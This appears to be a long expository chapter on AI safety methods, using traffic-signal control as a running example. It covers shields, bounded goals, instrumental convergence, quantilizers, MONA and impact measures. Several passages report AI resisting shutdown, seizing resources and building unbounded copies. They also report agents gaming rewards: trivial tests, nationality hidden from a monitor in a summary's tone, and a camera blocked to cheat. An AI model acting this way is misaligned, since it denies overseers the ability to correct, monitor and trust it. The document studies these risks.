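A shield can still improve traffic flow if engineers give it quantities to minimise instead of rules to enforce. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which each junction has its own shield, which receives the controller's command and the number of cars waiting on each approach. One quantity is the difference between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue. The other is a penalty for each command the shield changes. The shield minimises a weighted average of the two over the long run, so it overrides the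 controller only when the queues are uneven enough to outweigh the penalty.

Three members of this team had helped to test an earlier version on learned controllers. One controller, whose training had lacked variety, ran well for about half of a simulation, then the main road's light stuck on red and traffic stopped. A shield kept traffic moving by changing 20 commands, although nobody had designed it for that fault. In other tests, a shield with a low penalty for interfering did so too often and made delays worse, because its decisions, based on a simple model of the junction, were worse than the trained network's. The shield's guarantees also applied only to that simplified model of queues, not to the simulated roads.

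The earlier method treated the controller as a possible adversary, which made shields slow to compute. One shield took 632 seconds with queues counted up to nine cars. Pranger and colleagues instead estimate how the controller is likely to behave, which cuts the time to 0.16 seconds and makes it practical to compute a new shield while the system runs.

Their shields therefore update their traffic model as conditions change. They count how often each change in the queues follows each command, and give older observations less weight. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, the researchers blocked a section of highway, so cars detoured through smaller streets. Shields at six junctions cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller. That controller was a weak baseline, because its designers had optimised it for normal highway traffic and it could not adapt.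 Comparing the shields with an actuated controller would have been a harder test.

### Rules with a tolerated risk

Classical shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. For traffic rules, this can forbid almost every action. For example, no controller can guarantee that a queue will never block an ambulance station's exit, because enough cars could always arrive. The city might instead tolerate a small probability of a blocked exit.

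Heck and colleagues show that tolerating risk makes shields much harder to build. A popular type, the δ-shield, blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by too large a factor. Each step can pass this test while the total risk exceeds the limit, so δ-shields don't guarantee safety.

The researchers also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee the risk limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose half of all days are wet, and one timing plan is certain to block the ambulance exit. The tolerated risk is 50%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. A policy that uses the plan only on wet days or only on dry days is acceptable, but one that uses it on both is not. On a wet day, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on a dry one. If it allows the plan on both wet and dry days, it allows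 the unacceptable policy, but if it blocks the plan on either, it interferes with an acceptable one.

Heck and colleagues propose a shield that starts out strict and allows more as it processes records of past situations and actions. It remains safe throughout but may need a very large number of records before it becomes permissive.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the shield a risk budget. With each action, the policy outputs a risk budget for each situation that might follow, and the shield allows the action only if the average of these budgets, weighted by probability, is within the remaining budget. Suppose 1% remains and an action has a 20% chance of causing a long queue. The policy could assign 4% to the long queue and 0.25% to the other outcome, since $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 1$. Under mild assumptions, this shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is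 consistent with the impossibility proof because the policy now sets in advance how it will divide the risk between wet and dry days.

This method also works when the true probabilities are unknown. It estimates a range for each probability from samples and assumes the worst value in that range, so its guarantee holds with a stated confidence. In the team's experiments, shields that relied on single best estimates could break the safety limit. However, a range learned from last year's traffic may be wrong after a road closes, because the samples describe the network before the closure.

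*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about physics. One example is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track whose slope is unknown. At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$. At 20 metres per second, that is 200 metres if the brakes achieve 1 metre per second squared, but 400 if a downhill slope might halve that rate. The shield starts with the 400-metre figure and allows the train to accelerate closer to the limit as measurements rule out the worst slopes. Experts prove in advance that every such update is sound. A similar method could help a traffic shield set the yellow time on a hill, where stopping distance also depends on the braking rate.

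### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or other checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification within the model. In the shield for the three traffic rules, the signal model, the temporal formulas and the program that solves the game are very small versions of these three parts.

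The main public programme on this idea is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that its 2024 thesis set out to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme has since dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, an area that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists as cancelled. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. The programme still aims to build a mathematical toolkit for assurance, but ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, not city infrastructure.

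A common objection to safety proofs is that they cover only a model of the world. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about superintelligent AI, illustrates this with a memory chip. A proof based on the circuit diagram might show that no program can change a protected memory cell. But on real chips, rapid changes to neighbouring cells can disturb the protected one electrically. The proof is valid, but the diagram omits this effect.

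The traffic shield's proof covers only commands, so it doesn't rule out a faulty relay lighting a green lamp that nobody commanded. The conflict monitor partly fills this gap because it measures the voltage at the lamp terminals instead of relying on the shield's model. But that voltage doesn't prove that a driver can see the light, since a branch may hide it.

How serious the objection is depends on what the proof is meant to show. Proving that conflicting signals are never green at the same time requires a model of a few lamps and timers, which engineers can compare with the real equipment. Proving that the system will do no serious harm to the city would require a model of drivers, hospitals, businesses and politics, and nobody has one accurate enough. The same problem applies to any attempt to score how much an action changes the world, such as the penalties for side effects that some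 alignment researchers propose. A city can therefore get strong guarantees about how its signals behave, but not about their wider effects.

### A policy can obey every rule and still perform badly

None of the three rules requires the lights to move traffic well. The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained on a single pattern of trips chose only legal phases. But on the pattern least like that one, drivers going straight or turning left from one direction on the main road waited longer than under ordinary actuated control.

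Even under the version trained on varied patterns, drivers turning left from the cross street waited slightly longer than under actuated control. There were only 60 of these drivers an hour in each direction, and the researchers attribute the longer waits to the objective, which gives little priority to movements with few cars. A waiting rule would limit the delays but wouldn't remove the disadvantage.

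The transfer tests by Al Rafi and colleagues show more precisely where shields help. In one group of tests, the training simulator let the controller change from any phase to any other, while the test environment enforced the rules of US signal controllers. Some versions of the rules forbade about 43% of the changes. If the policy chose a forbidden change, the equipment held the current phase. A shield that picked the policy's highest-ranked legal alternative improved every method they combined it with, but this mismatch in rules was also one of the mildest problems in the study.

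Shields don't address the other problems, which concern the policy's information and objective. When commands took effect late, methods that predicted the traffic at the moment the lights would change removed most of the resulting delay, even at 60 seconds, three times the assumed lag. But when detectors failed completely, even the best available method often did worse than leaving the controller unchanged.

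These experiments covered only vehicles, so they do not show how such controllers would treat pedestrians. They suggest that a city can use shields and monitors to rule out specific dangers, but that performance needs separate tests under unfamiliar traffic and broken sensors. The transfer tended to reduce performance most in congested networks, where a city would most want a better controller.

### When every junction falls back at once

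Flashing red is a safe fallback for one junction because every driver has to stop and take turns, but it greatly reduces how many cars get through. Suppose the main road and side street from the earlier example bring 1,840 cars an hour to a junction, and one car can enter every 3 seconds while the lights flash. Then only 1,200 cars an hour get through, and the queue grows by 640 cars an hour. If there is room for 60 waiting cars before the next junction, the queue reaches it in less than 6 minutes and starts to block it, even though that junction's own signals are working.

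If all 20 junctions flash, fewer cars can enter the district, and queues that hold up ambulances and buses build on the roads leading into it. Each monitor may need to be reset on site, in which case two crews spending half an hour per junction would take five hours to restore the district. None of this breaks the rule against conflicting greens, so a proof that each junction is safe is little evidence that the network is safe.

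Ordinary hardware faults rarely affect many junctions at once, because relays at different junctions fail at different times. A shared controller or software update can cause the same error at all the junctions that rely on it. Robotaxis have the same weakness, since one company's cars run the same software and may all respond to an unusual situation by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in streets where the signals had gone dark and added to the congestion. Stopping is reasonable for a single car that can't interpret a junction, but many stopped cars can block a road that human drivers would have kept open.

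A city can reduce this risk by giving each junction more than one fallback. If the central controller sends an illegal request or stops responding, the local controller can return to its stored timing plan, which needs no connection to the other junctions. The junction then flashes red only for lamp faults, where there is no safer choice. Engineers can also install updates at a few junctions at a time. Tests of these measures need to cover the whole network and how long repairs would take.

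### The commands must be the only channel of influence

If a system can affect the world only through a fixed list of commands, the worst it can do is the worst sequence of those commands, however capable it is and whatever it is trying to achieve. A more capable policy might find a more damaging sequence than a crude one, and badly timed lights can kill someone by delaying an ambulance. But the three rules still limit every sequence to legal greens, full yellows and waits of at most 120 seconds at each junction. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined a powerful spam filter shutting down the internet, which no sequence of traffic-light commands could do.

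The argument holds only if the controller can do nothing except choose from its list of phases. If it runs on a computer with an internet connection, it has another way to act. It also has one if it can edit the shield's table or install its own updates, which is a good reason to keep the monitor's whitelist in physical wiring. Messages to staff count as well. A small network that outputs one of eight phase pairs can convey little, but a language model that also writes explanations and recommends changes can influence the engineers who maintain the rules.

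Engineers who want to rely on this argument therefore have to trace every route by which the controller's output leaves its computer, including logs, maintenance links and alerts. They can then remove each route, restrict it to a fixed format or include its effects in the safety analysis. This is a short job for a cabinet with one cable to the lamps, but it could be most of the work in a city control room, where the same software may share a network with cameras, maps and staff email.

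## Limits written into the goal

Restricting a controller's commands protects a city only while the controller has no other way to affect the world. If it found another way, a limit in the objective could still help, because the objective would not reward drastic action. Designers can limit how much the system has to achieve, how long the goal lasts, how many resources it may use, how hard it optimises or how far ahead it plans.

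### A street lamp with a budget

The example of a street corner kept at constant brightness, which the sun disturbs, comes from an online exchange about AI risk. A commenter used it to argue that "Narrow goals don't imply limited influence". An engineer replied that a sensible designer would instead ask for brightness within a broad band, which might lead to street lamps that also provide shade, but not to a plan to destroy the sun. Another commenter thought the band made no difference, because people might one day remove the lamp or waste energy it will need, so a capable enough AI would get rid of them and then keep the corner lit, at the dim end of the band, for a trillion years.

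The engineer then proposed a utility function of the form F(light) minus G(resources). For the district of 20 junctions, it might look like this:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{1825} F(d_t) - G(R)$$

Here $d_t$ is the average delay on day $t$ and $R$ is everything the controller uses up. $F$ gives one point for any day with an average delay of 30 seconds or less, and fewer points as the delay rises above that, so reducing the delay from 30 seconds to 29 earns nothing extra. $G$ grows faster than $R$, so doubling the resources used might quadruple the points lost. The sum stops after five years, when the city expects to review the system.

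Together, these limits cap what any plan can gain. If ordinary operation earns 0.9 points a day, perfect operation would add 0.1 points a day, or 182.5 points over 1,825 days. A plan that loses more points than that isn't worth carrying out, even if it is certain to work. Without the end date there is no cap, and a slight improvement that lasted a million years could justify almost any loss today. The engineer conceded that the lamp would still resist an early shutdown, but it would stop once further resistance lost more points than the remaining light could earn.

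The other commenters objected that the AI could get around the resource term by making money on the stock market, buying its own generator and cutting its electricity bill to zero, which would leave it free to expand. The engineer answered that $R$ covers all resources directed at the goal, wherever they come from, so money the AI earned would count. Someone also suggested that the AI could build a copy of itself with no budget limit. The same answer applies if $R$ includes what the copy spends, and an AI that could plan this could presumably work out what the copy would use.

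Whether these replies succeed depends on whether $R$ refers to actual spending or to a meter reading. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates the distinction with a chess robot. The robot can simply change the number in its internal register of games won, which achieves its goal if the goal is to raise that number but not if the goal is to win actual games. Similarly, a controller that minimises a meter reading has a reason to hide its spending from the meter. Making it minimise actual spending would remove that reason, but its designers would have to define "everything anyone spends because of this system" in terms a machine can evaluate, and nobody in the exchange knew how.

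A resource budget doesn't rule out harmful plans that use few resources. A single phone call falsely reporting a gas leak, for example, would empty the district's roads. Because the budget limits only the resources the system uses, some researchers prefer to penalise changes to the world directly.

### Instrumental convergence

The commenter who expected the lamp to get rid of people was relying on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many goals give a capable agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the simplest case, a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. In his earlier talk, he argued that such a robot would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve. He expected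 barriers to fail, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. If its designers forbade it to modify itself, it might build a separate agent to do the forbidden work.

That argument is weaker against a budget inside the goal. A system can raise its score by getting around a barrier, but under $F - G$ it lowers its score if it uses more resources than the plan is worth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* accordingly lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the exceptions to these drives.

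Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain aims because these would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this. The paper models the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. It defines a state's power as how well the agent could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions. A state from which the agent can reach many others has more power than a dead end such as shutdown.

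Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is "off". Any four different reward values can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest value in six of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown under the other 18. With a thousand states, it avoids shutdown under 99.9% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues use symmetries of this kind to prove the general result. It applies to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make staying alive optimal, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

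The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and can see the full state of the world, and its result about shutdown concerns average reward over an unlimited future. "Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with each shuffle counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that designers don't pick rewards that way, because they try to choose good ones, but add that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify. The agent also needs an action that prevents shutdown. A controller that can only choose among eight pairs of signal phases has no such action, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to resist.

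### How much of the thesis survives

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. It first points out a gap in Bostrom's formulation, which infers that agents will probably pursue something because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become billionaires, because trying would require giving up too much and would probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also separates the claim that something is useful from the claim that agents will probably pursue it.

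Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. In a one-off decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one option is to seize resources and the other is not to. Unlike many earlier models, Gallow's lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer the Earth.

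Gallow finds three biases in an agent with random desires. It leans towards options with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The third resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of its possible long-term plans begin with roulette, so it will probably play. Gallow also stresses that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever pick either.

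Philosophers still disagree about parts of this. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider it unsettled exactly how strong such arguments are, and note that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy its rivals.

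A city doesn't choose its controller's objective at random, so neither kind of result settles what the controller would do. That depends on its goal and the means available to it. If the goal is to minimise delay forever, a shutdown that brings back worse timings increases delay from then on, so a controller that can prevent the shutdown has a strong reason to do so. A controller whose goal covers only today's delay has no such reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, because that shutdown wouldn't affect its score.

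### A fixed amount and a deadline

An obvious way to limit a goal is to ask for a fixed amount. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might still never stop. The AI can't be certain that it has made exactly a million, since it may have miscounted or have false memories. Another check always makes success slightly more probable, so the AI keeps checking and builds more equipment to check with.

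A controller told to "bring average delay below 30 seconds" could keep checking its detectors indefinitely. Suppose success is worth 100 points, the chance of an undetected error starts at one in ten, and each check cuts that chance tenfold. The fifth check adds only 0.0009 points, but if checks carry no penalty, the controller still gains by making it. If each check subtracts 0.001 points, the controller stops after four. People stop checking for a similar reason, because they have other things to do.

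Gallow gives a different example of a harmless goal: fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible. An agent that stopped to acquire resources would deliver the milk later. A recent reply is that the agent could fetch the milk first and then take over the planet to make sure it really was milk. On this argument, a goal needs limits on both scale and time. "Deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" is safer, because nothing the agent does after ten minutes can change whether it succeeded. Under "as soon as possible", an agent that later found it had failed could still go back to the shop, so checking would still be useful.

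The same argument applies to repeating goals, such as making ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the Earth to recount this year's paperclips might provoke people to fight back, which would endanger next year's production. After thousands of recounts, that danger is greater than the chance that the count is still wrong.

This makes endless checking less of a worry, but a goal that repeats brings back a reason to resist shutdown. A controller that has to keep delay below 30 seconds every year can't do so next year if the city removes it this year. The argument assumes that the agent expects to lose a lot by resisting, and an agent confident of winning would reason differently. Even a small goal can put an agent in conflict with people if they are likely to interrupt it. Giving the controller a separate goal for each day, with no credit for later days, removes the reason to resist that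 comes from repetition, but it also removes any reason to leave the roads clear at midnight.

### Stopping at good enough

A maximiser searches for the highest possible score, while a satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 30 seconds, a satisficing controller could choose any of thousands of ordinary signal plans, but it could also evacuate the district, which meets the threshold too. The rule only determines when the search stops, so if the controller behaves well, that is because it happened to consider ordinary plans first.

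A satisficer may also be unstable. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that building a maximiser can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. A controller that had trouble getting delay below 30 seconds might hand the job to a new program that minimises delay without limit, leaving a maximiser running the city's lights.

The theorems about power also apply to satisficing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the earlier results from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. If most of the plans that reach the threshold involve staying on, an agent that picks among them will usually stay on. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme that goes further than satisficing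 and tries to do without a utility function.

### Quantilizers

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit how hard a system optimises. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans human engineers might choose, each weighted by how likely they are to choose it. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. With $q = 1$ it imitates the engineers, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that picks the highest-scoring plan they might conceivably choose.

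The safety guarantee follows from the way it picks. If $D(a)$ is the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is zero or positive, even one nobody has thought of,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what the engineers would cause. If one in a million of their daily timing plans leads to a disaster and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. A maximiser will choose the disastrous plan every time if that plan has the best score. MIRI reports that Taylor also showed that no other strategy that keeps expected harm this low does better.

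A risk of one in 10,000 may still be too high. If the controller picks a new plan every day, the chance of at least one disaster in a year could reach 3.6%, compared with 0.04% for the engineers. The risk is much greater if the controller picks each signal change separately. Suppose a jam requires five unusual changes in a row, and engineers would make each of them one time in a hundred. The engineers would cause the jam once in ten billion attempts. But if all five changes rank in the top 1%, the quantilizer makes every one of them and the jam is certain. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that is practical to run.

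The guarantee covers harm, but a city cares about the overall outcome, including benefits that the objective omits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the quantilizer has the best guarantee only if those omitted benefits have an upper limit. Suppose the engineers' plans are acceptable for pedestrians on average, but only because some are excellent and others terrible. The fastest plans for cars could all be among the terrible ones. If neither the omitted benefits nor the omitted harms have a limit, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

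Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a robot trained to maximise that score fell over. In another, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers forever. Quantilizers trained on human play beat the maximisers in all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, even though one of these, pinball, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

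### Where the base distribution comes from

All of this requires a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from, and warns that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble. For traffic signals, the obvious source is past timing plans, as with the trusted policy for a flawed objective. For new situations, the city would need a model that predicts what the engineers would do, and the model's mistakes would then become part of the base distribution.

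In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that such mistakes can matter even for an ideal imitator. Their theorem concerns KL regularisation, a penalty similar to the one that kept the flawed traffic objective close to human driving. One hypothesis about the engineers is that they always run the signals sensibly. Another is that they do so until the first citywide power cut, and from then on do whatever gives the best score. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator initially gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. Ten years of data without a power cut don't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour until one happens.

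When the power cut comes, a policy that follows the second hypothesis therefore incurs a penalty of at most about 20 bits, even if the real engineers would never behave that way. More training data helps very slowly, since there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does better, because it can raise the probability of this behavior from one in a million to only one in 10,000. But the city would have to base its calculation on the imitator's risk, even though the engineers' own risk was zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though they have no practical version yet. A simpler option for a signal controller is to return to its stored timing plan whenever conditions are unfamiliar.

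A quantilizer might also build helpers. MIRI expects it to avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to make any helpers it does build quantilizers too. These claims are compatible because the outcome depends on how often the trusted people build software. Timing plans never involve building software, but a system whose base distribution came from programmers' work would build it all the time.

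### Short horizons

Another approach limits how far ahead the system plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so it can teach a policy to accept less reward now to exploit a flaw in the objective later. A traffic controller might learn to slow certain trips so much that drivers stop making them within a few weeks, which would reduce average delay afterwards. Myopic training counts only the immediate reward, so it would never reinforce the weeks of slow traffic.

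Complete myopia makes a poor traffic controller. Changing phases takes 6 seconds of yellow and all-red, when hardly anyone moves, so a controller scored on the next 5 seconds would never change the lights voluntarily. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, solve this by adding an overseer's judgement. At step $i$, ordinary training maximises

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

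where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, maximises

$$r_i + r_i^A$$

where $r_i^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. An engineer who sees twelve cars waiting on the side street can approve a change of lights, although the change costs time now. The foresight comes from the engineer, so training rewards a long-term plan only if the engineer understands why it should work.

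Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones, even though both methods used the same rewards.

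In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor missed it. For instance, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

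The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into the hole, and the camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With a long planning horizon, the agent pushed one box in front of the camera and then scored with both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed only one box into the hole, as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without cheating.

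The approval must not depend on what happens as a result. When Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result, the summaries began to reveal nationality again. Engineers who approved signal changes by running the simulator forward to measure the delay would risk the same problem.

This is a drawback for traffic control, where a learned policy's advantage may come from patterns that no engineer would have predicted. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as skipping a pedestrian phase, and it removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. For present systems, they prefer better monitoring and don't recommend MONA.

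### Task-directed AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment theorist who co-founded MIRI, combined several of these limits in a proposal for what he calls task-directed AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. A task-directed AGI would carry out a series of orders from people rather than pursue one open-ended goal. Each order would be limited in scope and achievable with bounded effort and resources, and further effort would gain little. The system would also optimise mildly and keep its side effects small, and people could check its plans or shut it down.

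For the district, an order might be "propose timings for these 20 junctions for next Monday that keep average delay below 30 seconds, using one hour of computing". The deadline removes the system's reason to protect next year's results, the threshold makes extreme plans unnecessary, and the hour of computing limits the search. Each limit covers a weakness of another, so the combination is more convincing than any one alone. The order still needs a way to rule out harmful plans that are quick and need few resources, and its limits have to apply to any helper the system builds.

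A system with a narrower objective still needs these limits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that leaving terms out of a reward to make it narrower usually doesn't make it unhackable. If the system can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

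### Training a system to have a limited goal

Everything so far assumes that the system pursues the goal its designers wrote. But a learned controller is shaped by the scores it receives in training, so a limit written into the goal has no effect on the controller's behavior unless the limit changes some of those scores.

Suppose engineers train one controller to minimise delay and another whose reward plateaus at 30 seconds. If delay in the simulator never falls below 35 seconds, and the two formulas agree above the plateau, both controllers receive identical rewards and training will produce the same policy. Similarly, a controller can't learn to keep to a budget in a simulator with nothing to buy, or to a five-year deadline in one that runs for an hour at a time. The limits are documented, but nobody knows whether the policy would stay within them when they mattered.

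The mismatch may also make a system safer than its formula. A person asked to manage a factory knows without being told that the job doesn't include taking over the town. Some alignment researchers think training on ordinary tasks could produce goals with similar unstated limits, though they are unsure whether this would happen by default.

A related problem is how to train a quantilizer, which one participant in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter called an open question. In experiments, Carey worked around this by training a network to imitate the best human examples, but the network only approximated the distribution that the guarantee requires.

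A city can at least test whether the controller learned the limits that its simulator can represent. Engineers could run the controller in light traffic, with delay already at 20 seconds, and see whether it leaves the timings alone or keeps changing them to save another second. They could also deduct points for each change of plan and check that the controller makes fewer changes as the penalty rises.

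## Penalties for changing the world too much

An impact measure is a formula for how much an action changes the world. Designers subtract it from the reward to discourage disruption, including disruption that uses too few resources for a resource budget to prevent. If this worked, they wouldn't have to list every possible harm in advance.

### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein, who imagined the spam filter that shuts down the internet, propose the utility function

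$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ measures how well the system does the task, $R$ measures how far the world differs from one in which nobody switched the system on, and $\mu$ is the weight given to that difference. Because the task score has an upper limit and the penalty doesn't, doing the task extremely well can't make up for a huge disruption.

Defining the penalty $R$ is hard because every action changes something. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote then swings a very close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, since any small event could have done the same. They therefore compare what someone could have predicted with and without the AI, rather than what actually happened.

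Their main proposal describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

where $V_w$ is one combination of values for all the variables, $X$ means that the AI was switched on, and $\neg X$ means that it was not. This version can miss large changes. Suppose the world would end up in one of a thousand equally likely combinations without the AI, and in one of a thousand completely different ones with it. The AI has changed everything, but $R$ is only 0.001. Adding up the differences, instead of taking the largest, would avoid this.

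They also suggest measuring how much it would matter to learn that the AI had been on, across a wide range of possible goals. Another option is to measure how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell that the AI had been on.

A system that has no effect on the world is useless, so the penalty has to allow the intended effects. Designers could exclude the system's output from the comparison, but the output would then be as dangerous as before. For a controller that can only choose signal phases, this would leave nothing to penalise, because all its effects come from those choices. Another idea is to split a task between two AIs. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, for example, each AI works out one coordinate and plans as if the other were off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low.

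Armstrong and Levinstein concede several problems. The AI calculates the penalty $R$ with its own probability estimates, which it might alter. Many low-impact AIs could also have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein can patch this second problem by making each AI indifferent to the others, but they point out that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the system is safe.

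### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Later proposals measure what the agent would still be able to do after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define relative reachability as

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

The actual state of the world at time $t$ is $s_t$, and $s'_t$ is the baseline state it is compared with. $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $|S|$ is their number. The reachability $\rho(x; y)$ is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the fewest steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$, or zero if it can't get there. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a typical value is 0.99. The formula averages how much harder the states have become to reach, and ignores any that have become easier.

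At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large and it can't make one otherwise, but it will walk around a vase that only slightly blocks its path.

An older measure checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred more, but not by much. Suppose each vase is either whole or broken and the agent can't repair any. Breaking one vase puts half of all combinations of whole and broken vases out of reach, breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts nearly all out of reach. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

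Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, replaces the reward with

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

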